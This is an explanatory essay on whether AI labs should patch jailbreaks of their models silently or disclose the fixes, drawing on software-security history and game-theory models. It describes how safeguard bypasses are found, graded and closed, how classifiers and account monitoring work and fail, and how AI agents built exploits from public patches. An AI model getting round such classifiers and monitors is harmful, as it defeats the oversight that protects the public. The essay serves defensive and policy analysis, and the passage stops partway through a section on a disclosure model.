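# Silent patching versus public disclosure of fixes to AI safeguard bypasses

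## What is a fix to an AI safeguard bypass, and who can be told about it?

A safeguard bypass, commonly called a jailbreak, is a technique that gets an AI model to give help its developer has tried to block, such as working instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Once the developer learns of a bypass, it can usually fix the flaw, at least mostly, by changing the model or the software around it. The developer can then patch silently, telling no one outside the company about the flaw or the fix, or it can tell a few outsiders privately or disclose the information publicly.

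The lab is the company that runs the model and maintains its safeguards. A finder is anyone outside the lab who discovers a bypass, and an attacker is someone who wants to use one to do harm. The same person can be both a finder and an attacker. Labs, finders and attackers interact again with each new bypass, and how a lab handles one affects what the others expect it to do next time. Game theorists call this a repeated game.

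### Safeguards on a hosted model

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning users send requests over the internet and never hold a copy. This lets the lab put several safeguards between a request and a harmful answer.

The innermost one is refusal training, in which the lab trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Trained models still comply with some of them. *Path to Astra* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in cybersecurity bypass tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI usually runs such tests on the model without its other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models wrote the prompts in the fixed test set specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to look worse.

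Classifiers are separate AI systems that check the request to a model, its answer, or both, and can stop the exchange. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer, two-stage design. A lightweight detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which checks both sides of the exchange. The system adds about 1% to the computation required.

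Monitoring happens over a longer period. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. Anthropic runs classifiers offline that need too much computation for live use, partly to spot new bypasses. When monitoring turns up a violation, the lab can ban the account. A ban can stop an attacker before a bypass works, because developing one takes many failed attempts that the lab can see. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models with the labs' cooperation, attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards with the banning system switched off for its testers. By the end, finding a universal attack set off so many flags that an ordinary user would probably have been banned first, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

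### Narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) grades bypasses by how far they get past that margin. A minor bypass produces an answer that the classifier would have blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful bypass unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unblocks a whole class of them.

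Testers worry most about universal bypasses because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, as Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at UK AISI. A trick that extracts one toxic sentence is no use for such a project, but an attacker can keep reusing a universal bypass.

Definitions of a "universal" bypass differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a technique that works on a majority of the test questions in one domain, which in that paper is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses it more broadly, for cases where the same added text unlocks many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A lab that announces "no universal bypass" under one definition may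 therefore have one under another.

On either definition, universal bypasses of well-defended models are rare but can be found. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that a public bounty on Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two task-specific bypasses and no universal one. Cunningham and colleagues' final system also went through 1,700 hours of paid attacks without a universal bypass. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal bypasses of an earlier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Davies's team had broken every model it had tried, though the time it took rose from ten minutes for one model, using an attack that was already public, to over seven hours for another released six months later. Ten minutes was still typical outside the domains that labs defend most heavily.

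### How a lab closes a bypass

Much of the earlier research sought a defence that would stop every attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested a less ambitious approach, because even the best defences had been publicly bypassed within hours of release. A lab could watch for new bypasses and quickly block each one, along with similar ones.

To test this, the researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six known bypass strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. The best of the five ways they tried of using this material was to retrain an input classifier on the imitations mixed with harmless requests. Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of altered versions the defence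 had never seen by 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, attacks on the retrained system still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. A filter built from text patterns did nearly as well on the familiar attacks but much worse on the altered ones.

Those are very good numbers, but a lab shouldn't expect to match them in practice. The researchers altered the attacks using a fixed list of modifications, whereas a real attacker keeps probing the patched system for something new. The method also assumes that somebody notices the bypass early and that the first few successful attacks do little damage. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that fast patching may not be enough where a single answer could cause substantial harm. They also warned that attackers who learn exactly how a lab's response works may be able to design around it.

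At AI labs in 2025 and 2026, fixing a bypass started with a report from a government tester, a researcher in a bounty programme or the lab's own monitoring. OpenAI also watched social media for new bypasses, according to *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Labs searched for bypasses themselves too, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6.

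Next the lab tries to reproduce the bypass, since a reported bypass may not be real. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have broken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real bypass (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). If the lab can reproduce it, engineers work out how serious the bypass is and gather variants, either from the finder or by generating them as Peng and colleagues did.

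Developers then change something, not necessarily a classifier. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports in 2025. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to fixes to OpenAI's policy enforcement, and some to extra classifier training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company patched certain flaws individually but responded to one universal bypass with a new safeguard architecture, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place.

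Before release, the lab needs to measure how often the new version blocks the bypass and its variants, and how often it refuses harmless requests. A lab can nearly always block more attacks by lowering the score at which a classifier steps in, but the classifier will then refuse more harmless requests too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore held the refusal rate fixed when comparing classifiers. They set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then counted successful attacks. They also tried the final system in shadow deployment, where it ran on live traffic but couldn't block anything. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic, down from 0.38% for the first generation. A hurried fix can increase refusals of harmless requests. When Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier in June 2026, it blocked the reported technique over 99%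 of the time but also stopped more routine coding work. Anthropic later loosened a different boundary. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that lets through many more benign biology questions.

After deployment, the lab keeps the old bypass on file. OpenAI reruns bypasses from earlier testing periods against new models to make sure they still fail. Classifiers also become less effective as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of ten months of real user conversations, found that a detector trained once did poorly against newer attacks, but that weekly retraining could keep up because universal bypasses evolved fairly slowly.

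The time a fix takes varies widely. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart to UK AISI, reported two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A fix that requires a new architecture takes far longer. Anthropic's draft scale for grading bypasses also includes cases with no near-term remedy, where the technique exploits some basic ability of the model.

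### Five things a lab can do with the news

Silent patching is the easiest option, because a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone outside. One Fable 5 safeguard, unrelated to any bypass, at first gave worse answers without notice to people who wanted help training advanced language models. Anthropic made this visible after protests, as recounted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. People who already have a bypass will notice when it stops working, and after a few more tries they can guess why. Silence reliably hides the fix only from people who never had the technique, including other labs, customers and most researchers.

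A lab can instead privately notify a government or other labs, whose models may be vulnerable to the same technique. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant bypasses and to share the new safeguards so that the officials could test them independently.

In a bare announcement, a developer tells the public that a fix exists and little else. OpenAI came close to this before the Astra release, when it said that bypasses from earlier rounds of testing "remain covered". Readers could tell that earlier testing had found bypasses, but not how many or what kind.

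A developer can disclose more by publishing a general description that omits the instructions for carrying out the bypass. OpenAI's account of its work with the two government institutes gives the number of reports, the kinds of repair and how long the ChatGPT Agent flaws took to fix. Anthropic's account, published the same day in September 2025, also names the broad types of weakness that testers found.

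Cunningham and colleagues published full technical detail about attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers. They described two classes of attack, with illustrations, and measured how far two specific attacks lowered the model's score on a science test. The same paper introduced a replacement built to resist both classes. On Anthropic's draft scale, a bypass gets the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential and the highest if it is already public, so publishing a technique that still works can by itself raise its severity.

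A lab can also make more than one of these choices in sequence. UK AISI and OpenAI worked in private from May 2025, and the public description followed in September. In coordinated disclosure, the parties agree beforehand on a private report, then a fix, then publication at a set time. The quiet period before publication is called an embargo. The lab doesn't always control disclosure, since whoever finds a bypass can publish it at any moment. CNAS proposes a standing government process that would reproduce reported bypasses, test them on other companies' models and authorise disclosure.

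### How this differs from a software patch

Much of this vocabulary comes from software security, where companies have argued over disclosure for decades. The analogy is useful but inexact. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than bypasses.

| | Software patch | Fix to a hosted model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Users or administrators install it, often late | The lab installs it once and users do nothing |
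| Effect | Usually removes the flaw from the code | Makes the bypass less likely to work |
| Variants | Usually need another flaw or an incomplete patch | Some may survive |
| Testing by outsiders | Anyone with a copy, in private | Anyone with an account, under the lab's monitoring |
| What outsiders can study | Often the changed code itself | Only which requests get through |
| Copies beyond reach | Old versions, until users update | None for a hosted model; open weights stay out for good |

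An attacker who compares a patched program with the old version can sometimes work out the flaw and attack machines whose owners haven't updated. With a hosted model, he can't see the changed code and has no outdated copies to attack, but he can keep trying to get past the fix. If the fix stops 99% of attempts, a patient attacker with several accounts may need only about a hundred tries to succeed, unless monitoring catches him first or the failures all have the same cause.

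Most of the table doesn't apply to models with open weights. Weights are the numbers that make a model work, and some developers release them for anyone to download and run. These developers can publish a safer version but can't take back the old one, and a copy on somebody's own machine may have no classifier or account system around it. An attacker with the weights also doesn't need a clever prompt because, as Davies points out, he can remove the guardrails by altering the weights directly.

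## Why did software security come to favour announcing fixes?

Software companies mostly announce their security fixes today because outsiders spent decades making secrecy damaging to them. A vendor (the company that makes a program) has little reason to hurry when it learns of a flaw privately. Fixing the flaw takes engineers away from work that brings in revenue, and customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Into the 1990s, many vendors left reports unaddressed for months, and some threatened the people who had sent them.

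### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now known as CERT/CC. The centre passed reports of flaws to vendors and published advisories, usually once a fix existed. This mainly changed the incentives of people who found flaws, because they could now report them to the centre if the vendor ignored them. It put little new pressure on vendors, since CERT/CC was generally willing to wait for a fix.

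Finders who got tired of waiting turned to full disclosure. They published everything they knew, often including an exploit (working attack code), whether or not a fix existed. The Bugtraq mailing list, founded in 1993, became their main outlet. Full disclosure was meant to put pressure on the vendor, who now had angry customers and a public problem, but it also helped attackers. In 2001, after a summer of damaging worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called the practice "information anarchy". His complaint was only partly fair, because the best known of those worms, Code Red, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about a month before. It spread because so many administrators hadn't installed the fix.

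The compromise that emerged was coordinated disclosure, which asks finders to delay publication in return for public credit and often a bounty. Versions of it differ in who picks the publication date. CERT/CC announced in 2000 that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, with or without a patch. Many vendors preferred to choose the date, and Google's researchers accepted this for over a decade. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, recalls that under this arrangement many fixes took more than six months and some never came. When Google set up the team in 2014, it gave vendors a fixed 90 days, after which it would publish regardless. The deadline put pressure back on vendors, and because it was fixed, they found it harder to persuade researchers to give them more time.

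Vendors mostly met the 90-day deadline. Google (2015) reported that they had fixed 85% of the team's first 154 repaired bugs within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 bugs filed and fixed since the previous October. The second figure overstates vendors' compliance, because the post came out in February, so no bug in that group could have taken much more than four months, and bugs still open weren't counted. The longer record is more convincing. By July 2025 the team had 2,131 reports under the 90-day policy and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often.

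Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how much of this the deadline caused. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors prioritised its reports over those with no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that others had reported.

The team argues that publishing an unfixed flaw, though it looks reckless, rarely helps attackers much. A typical report covers only one of the flaws an attacker would need to combine, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually find a substitute for that flaw. This argument was reasonable when building the rest took an expert weeks.

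### The argument over silent patches

A vendor that fixes a flaw promptly still has to decide whether to tell anyone. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers*, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the vulnerability response section at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that a silent patch keeps the flaw secret mostly from people who would have used the information for defence. Attackers have the skill and motive to find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one, but an administrator with a hundred updates waiting does not, and needs an advisory to know which to install first. Security companies need the same information to write detection rules.

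Linux developers, by contrast, have long treated a security fix as one more bug fix. They put it into the public code without a label, hoping that nobody will notice it among the other changes. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes maintainers of other projects going further and hiding fixes in unrelated reformatting. These practices slowed attackers somewhat when the attackers were people with limited patience for reading code.

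The same article contains the best recent argument against disclosing too much. In July 2026, researchers announced that they had found a serious flaw in Fastjson, a widely used programming library, but held back the details. Other people went looking for the flaw and had working exploits before the full write-up appeared. Something similar happened with a flaw in WordPress, the website software. Project Zero had earlier held that announcing only a flaw's existence gives attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has flaws. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it had done so. Willis (2025) explained that this would help companies further down the supply chain prepare.

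Both views can be right, depending on how specific the hint is. Hearing that there is a bug in Android's media software helps attackers very little. But if they hear that somebody has a working attack on the current version of one library, and that library's latest code changes are public, they know to read those changes.

Beardsley allows one main exception to his rule, which covers most AI models. If the vendor hosts the product and users have no patch to install, a short delay before the announcement does them little harm, because "they're getting patched for free". He would accept a delay of a few days to a couple of weeks, but finds it nearly impossible to justify withholding details for weeks on end or permanently.

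Beardsley is also wary of telling a favoured group about fixes first. In June 2026 Broadcom expanded a programme that gives paying customers of its Spring software early access to security fixes, and he points out that a well-funded attacker can also buy a subscription.

### Copy Fail and the broken embargo

The quiet Linux approach failed publicly in spring 2026. Copy Fail was a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The security firm Theori discovered it with help from its own AI tools, according to The Record. The kernel's security team received the report on 23 March, developers committed a fix to the public code on 1 April, and the announcement followed on 29 April, according to a notice from UCLA (2026). By then the fix had been public for four weeks, but most Linux distributions (the packaged versions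 people install, such as Ubuntu) released since 2017 were still vulnerable. A working exploit was online within 24 hours, and there were reports of real attacks by the next day.

On a security mailing list, one critic called the disclosure "pretty disastrous" and blamed both the reporters and a kernel process he found opaque and seemingly hostile. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, replied, "Hostile to whom? Distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases?" His question implies that distributions should take every regular release, and that if they did, they wouldn't need to know which fixes matter for security. Many distributions don't take every release, and their users were the ones exposed.

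Meanwhile, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had noticed that the Copy Fail repair was insufficient. He reported two related flaws, together called Dirty Frag, to the kernel maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a public developers' list, as Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* recounts. Anyone could now read the code, though its significance was still secret. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

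On 7 May, Kim sent the details to a private list for distributions, five days before their planned publication. That same day, someone outside the embargo published an exploit for one of the flaws. With the distributions' agreement, Kim then released everything less than a day into the embargo, although the second flaw had no patch yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* reported that Kim and others then worked on fixes in a hurry.

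Although this looked like a leak, the programmer SiCk (2026), who had published one of the exploits, explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he had built it solely by reading the public fix and seeing what it repaired. Brad Spengler, a well-known Linux security developer, had already remarked publicly that the fix resembled Copy Fail. SiCk said he had no contact with anyone inside the embargo and didn't know about the 12 May date. He vouches only for his own exploit, and The Record could not identify the third party Kim referred to, so a leak elsewhere remains possible. But an embargo offers little protection if someone can work out the attack from the public fix.

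### How AI shortens the time from patch to exploit

A specialist often needed days or weeks to compare a patched program with the old one and build an attack from the difference, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do this job. Defenders used that time to install the patch, but it was often too short. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) notes that a fix in the main Linux code often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to reach the versions people run.

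Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, measured both halves of this race on Android phones, which run a modified Linux kernel. They built an automated system that collected public Linux fixes and filtered out those irrelevant to Android. For each remaining fix, it picked an Android version that still had the flaw. An AI agent then tried to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app and, if that worked, to use it to take full control of the phone. The system had no general internet access, so the agent couldn't copy an existing exploit. A separate evaluator ran each finished attack on a fresh virtual phone with its normal defences switched on.

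The agents triggered 38 of 152 candidate flaws and produced working exploits for 17. The successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees, using models that anyone can buy. When the researchers adapted the attacks to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 attempts succeeded. Fixes that reached those phones during the study arrived a median of 181 days after becoming public in Linux, though that median is based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone.

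Most of the 152 candidates did not lead to a working exploit, and the median cost excludes these failures, but an attacker needs only one success. The study is also relevant to silent patching, because only 3 of the 17 exploited flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins. A phone maker relying on the bulletins would have had no warning of the other 14, which the agents exploited without needing a bulletin.

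Project Zero now plans on the assumption that no time passes between a patch and an exploit. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls this a "reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

Records of actual attacks don't yet show that AI has collapsed the time from disclosure to attack. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) covers a decade of public data, including more than 300,000 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws. The number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but neither the time from disclosure to attack nor the time from report to fix had changed noticeably. These findings are compatible with the Android results, which measure what an attacker could do. Public records include only attacks that somebody noticed, and criminals may already have had more usable flaws than they could exploit.

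Security Boulevard (2026) cites an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin on average a week before the patch is available. This figure is not evidence of whether attackers learn from patches, since those attacks start before there is a patch to study.

### Shorter deadlines

A 90-day embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. If those rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, the chance of one within 90 days is about 1.4%, a risk most people would accept to get a proper fix. An embargo is harder to justify when a second researcher finds the flaw after nine hours, as happened with Dirty Frag.

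Anthropic gives rediscovery as its reason for cutting its own disclosure deadlines. The company uses Claude to search other people's software for flaws, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no figure. Project Zero announced its own cuts three days earlier, in November 2026, but the two policies differ.

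| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
| If the vendor needs longer | No grace period | 14 more days on request, if a fix is in progress |
| Technical details after a patch | Published on the deadline, however recent the patch | Usually held for 30 days after the patch, down from 45 |
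| Flaws already under attack | 7 days, under Google's general policy | 7 days |

The most important difference is whether to wait after a patch before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* justifies waiting on the grounds that it gives users time to install the fix before attackers get the full explanation. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out the details from the patch almost immediately, so waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy. The Android study supports her argument where the changed code is public and the attacker is capable. Waiting might still slow down less capable attackers, because a ready-made exploit would save them significant work.

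Anthropic and Silvanovich also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives serious flaws less time because they can do more damage. Silvanovich thinks severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, so the date shouldn't depend on it.

Vendors warned Project Zero that abruptly shortening its disclosure deadline could backfire. Some might fix a minor bug that had a deadline before a serious one that didn't, and others might decide they could never meet a 30-day deadline and stop trying. The team therefore chose to phase the change in. It accepts that delaying disclosure still protects users somewhat, though less than it used to.

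A deadline also has to be enforced to affect vendors, and Anthropic's record here is mixed. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of those flaws had been patched, according to Anthropic (2026). Months earlier, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck had complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. In November Anthropic acknowledged a backlog of overdue serious flaws and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension is understandable because open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and publishing thousands of unfixed flaws would mostly hurt the people who use the software.

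In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, considered the more drastic step of treating any flaw found with AI as trivial for others to find, and dropping the embargo entirely. He added that handling the flood of reports in private was already causing accidental leaks, and that working in the open would let more people help with fixes. Colleagues replied that AI searches are slow and expensive, so one person finding a flaw doesn't make it easy for everyone to find. Stanley settled for telling his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

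None of these deadlines applies to safeguard bypasses. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, and a separate policy governs what outsiders report about its own products. The rule therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to publish anything about a bypass of Claude.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns part of the norm into a legal duty. After releasing a security update, a manufacturer must publish information about the flaw it fixed, including a description, the affected products, the severity and what users should do. In justified cases where publication would do more harm than good, the manufacturer may delay it, but only until users have had a chance to install the patch. This duty applies from 11 December 2027. A separate duty to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities began on 11 September 2026.

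The Act covers "products with digital elements", which broadly means software and connected devices that a company puts on the EU market. It also covers a manufacturer's own remote servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. A model that people use only through a website is a standalone service, which the Act generally does not cover. But a lab's phone or desktop app is a product, and the Act could cover the hosted model behind it as the app's remote processing.

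Even then, it isn't clear that a bypass is the kind of flaw the Act covers. The legal definition is a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit. A trick that lets somebody steal data through an AI app fits easily, but one that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon fits much less well. The justification for delay also depends on users having to install the patch, so for a hosted model it would end as soon as the lab deployed the fix.

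### The reasons that remain when nobody installs anything

Much of the case for announcing software fixes is that users have to act on them. Administrators need to know which update is urgent, and companies that can't patch yet need to know what to watch for. These reasons mostly don't apply to a hosted model, because the provider applies the fix. The strongest objection to silent patching is that attackers can learn about the flaw by studying the changed code, and that mostly doesn't apply either, because they can't see the code.

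Disclosure holds vendors accountable even when users have no update to install. Google's researchers moved to deadlines because vendors who controlled the disclosure date took six months or longer, and a lab that never reveals when it learned of a bypass can be just as slow without anyone noticing. Publication also lets outsiders check the repair. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely, and it took an outsider to notice that the Copy Fail repair was inadequate. Fixes to a model's safeguards are, if anything, more likely to be partial. Customers who relied on a safeguard may also want to know that it was failing last month, even if it works today.

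Helping others learn from a flaw is another reason to announce fixes that doesn't depend on updates. Project Zero publishes technical details after a fix partly so that other people can design defences against a whole class of flaws. Publishing later keeps most of this benefit, since a researcher studying a type of weakness can usually wait a few months. But learning requires more detail than the other reasons for disclosure, so publishing for this purpose is the most likely to help attackers target other systems with the same weakness.

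Beardsley observes that silent patching may also lead a vendor's own future engineers to reintroduce a flaw, because nobody told them about the first one. A lab that keeps a file of old bypasses to test against, as OpenAI does, can largely prevent this without telling the public, but engineers at other labs don't have that file.

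## What do game models of vulnerability disclosure predict?

Economists have modelled the disclosure of software flaws as a game since the early 2000s. They list the players, each player's possible moves and the payoff from every combination of moves, then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only their own move. The models help separate arguments that depend on users being slow to install patches from those that still apply when an AI lab installs the fix itself.

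In the older models, non-disclosure also means leaving the flaw unfixed, because the models assume that releasing a patch reveals the flaw. But an AI lab can fix a hosted AI model without disclosing the fix, so a result that favours non-disclosure in the older models isn't an argument for silent patching.

### Why a vendor left alone is too slow

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the standard model of disclosure deadlines, a two-player game. A coordinator acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, first sets a protected period, after which it will publish the flaw. The vendor then chooses when to release a patch.

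A vendor pays more to produce a patch faster. Until the patch arrives, attacks cost customers money, and the vendor bears only part of that cost, through lost sales and a worse reputation. Let C be the cost of the patch, L the customers' total losses and λ the fraction of L that the vendor takes into account. The vendor minimises C + λL, while the coordinator wants to minimise C + L. Because λ is less than one, the vendor gives less weight to each extra day of exposure than the coordinator does, and patches later than the coordinator would like.

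The best deadline lies between instant disclosure and permanent secrecy, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose a patch that is ready on day t costs $3.6 million divided by t. Customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor takes a quarter of those losses into account.

| Coordinator's policy | Patch ready | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
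|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 38 | $95,000 | $380,000 | $475,000 |
| Publish on day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Never publish | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

With a 60-day deadline, the vendor patches on the deadline. It has no reason to finish early, and waiting until day 61 would save it only about $1,000 in development costs while adding $2,500 to the losses it cares about. Instant publication produces the fastest patch, but customers suffer 38 days of heavy attacks before it arrives.

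The best deadline is shorter when attackers can easily find the flaw themselves. If customers in this example lost $8,000 a day even while the flaw was secret, the best deadline would be about 38 days. Anthropic gave the same reason for cutting its deadlines.

The vendor in this model is slow even if users install patches immediately. Nizovtsev and Thursby note in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities* that they solved the model with both instant and gradual installation in an earlier version of the paper, and that the results were qualitatively the same. The argument therefore also applies to hosted AI models, whose users have no patches to install. It may be stronger there, because λ is probably smaller. If someone uses a bypassed model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may not be the lab's customer and may never learn that a model was involved.

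AI labs' record doesn't clearly show this slowness. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws quickly without a public deadline, though the report came from a government institute and OpenAI chose to publicise the case. A lab has less to fear from an unknown researcher, because it can leave that person's report in a queue without anyone else knowing.

A deadline for fixing AI bypasses would also need a coordinator willing to publish any bypass the lab hasn't fixed in time. If the bypass helps people make weapons, publishing it could hurt many people who have no dealings with the lab. If the lab expects the coordinator to back down, the deadline gives it no reason to fix the bypass sooner.

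### When a patch helps the attacker

Arora and colleagues' model is mainly about getting the vendor to release a patch. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network security*, looked at what happens after it does. In their model, a software firm decides how much to invest in security and whether to disclose flaws found after the sale, and each customer decides whether to install the update. The update protects only customers who install it, while disclosing the flaw helps hackers attack everyone else.

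The trade-off depends mostly on how many customers install the update. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each customer has a 20% chance of being attacked while the flaw is secret. Disclosure raises this to 80% for customers without the update and lowers it to zero for those with it. If half of them install it, the average risk doubles to 40%. Disclosure reduces attacks only if more than three quarters install the update, and even then installing it takes customers some time and trouble.

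A fix to a hosted model reaches all its users, so none are left unpatched for attackers to target, however much easier the announcement makes the attack.

Choi and colleagues treat the hacker as a fixed hazard. Canann (2019), in *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, models him as a player who maximises profit. He can pay to search for an unknown flaw (a zero-day), exploit a flaw the vendor has just patched, or give up. Exploiting the patched flaw costs him nothing, because Canann assumes a hacker can easily work out the flaw from the update.

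Users in this model differ in how much they have at stake. A user with stake s gains s × v from working software, or loses s × D if the hacker succeeds. Installing an update reduces every user's payoff by the same amount, c. If the hacker attacks through the patch, a user installs it when s exceeds c/(v + D), because a successful attack would both deprive him of the software's value and do damage. Users with less at stake don't install it. The vendor picks the policy that is best for users as a whole.

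Canann finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker expects searching for a new flaw to be worthwhile. If he doesn't, he gives up under secrecy and nobody is hurt. Disclosure can then only make things worse, because it would let him attack everybody who doesn't update without having to search, and would put the rest to the trouble of updating.

If searching takes little effort, the hacker will attack regardless of what the vendor does. Disclosure may then help by drawing him away from unknown flaws, which users can't defend against, towards one they can fix. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many users update. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of success and takes enough effort that the hacker would rather exploit the disclosed flaw. Disclosure then helps only if the people who don't update hold less than 30% of the total stake, and the effort of updating lowers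 that limit further.

When searching takes even less effort, the hacker sometimes uses the patch and sometimes looks for a new flaw anyway. Fewer users then find it worthwhile to update, because the update doesn't protect them from the new flaw.

In 2019 Canann thought the evidence favoured less disclosure because hackers appeared to be moving away from zero-days. He cited a report by the security firm Symantec that only 27% of the 140 targeted-attack groups it tracked had ever used one. AI agents have since made it much easier to search for vulnerabilities. Under the model, this strengthens the case for disclosure wherever enough people install patches.

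For hosted AI, if updating is no burden to users and everyone gets the fix, the hacker in the model gains nothing by exploiting the fixed flaw. Releasing the fix is then never worse for users than leaving the flaw open, however hard it is to search for another. But the model gives no reason to choose between announcing the fix and releasing it quietly, because users are equally safe either way.

Canann also considers a vendor that charges for updates, as Microsoft planned to do for Windows 7 from January 2020, which means a hacker must also pay to learn from a patch. In the model, this can leave users better off despite the fee, and the hacker wouldn't buy the update if the fee exceeded everything he could steal. No realistic subscription costs that much. Hosting the software is a more effective barrier because the attacker can't buy a copy of the changed safeguard.

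### Why well-meaning finders publish

In Nizovtsev and Thursby's model, the person who finds the flaw decides whether to make it public, rather than a vendor or a coordinator as in the models described so far. The players are the vendor, "white hats", who use the software and want to avoid being attacked, and "black hats", who want to attack others. Any white hat or black hat may find the flaw. A white hat who finds it always tells the vendor and chooses only whether to tell everyone else too.

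If the finder publishes the vulnerability, each black hat attacks one system at random. The vendor then has to issue a fix immediately, and the game ends. With B black hats, W white hats and a loss of C for each victim, the finder's expected loss is about BC/W, or slightly less if the attacks take time to prepare.

If a white hat who finds a flaw keeps quiet, the flaw stays open, because in the basic version of the model the vendor doesn't consider a fix worth the expense until the flaw is public. Black hats who discover the flaw independently can then attack in secret, and their number grows over time. Another white hat may also find the flaw and publish it.

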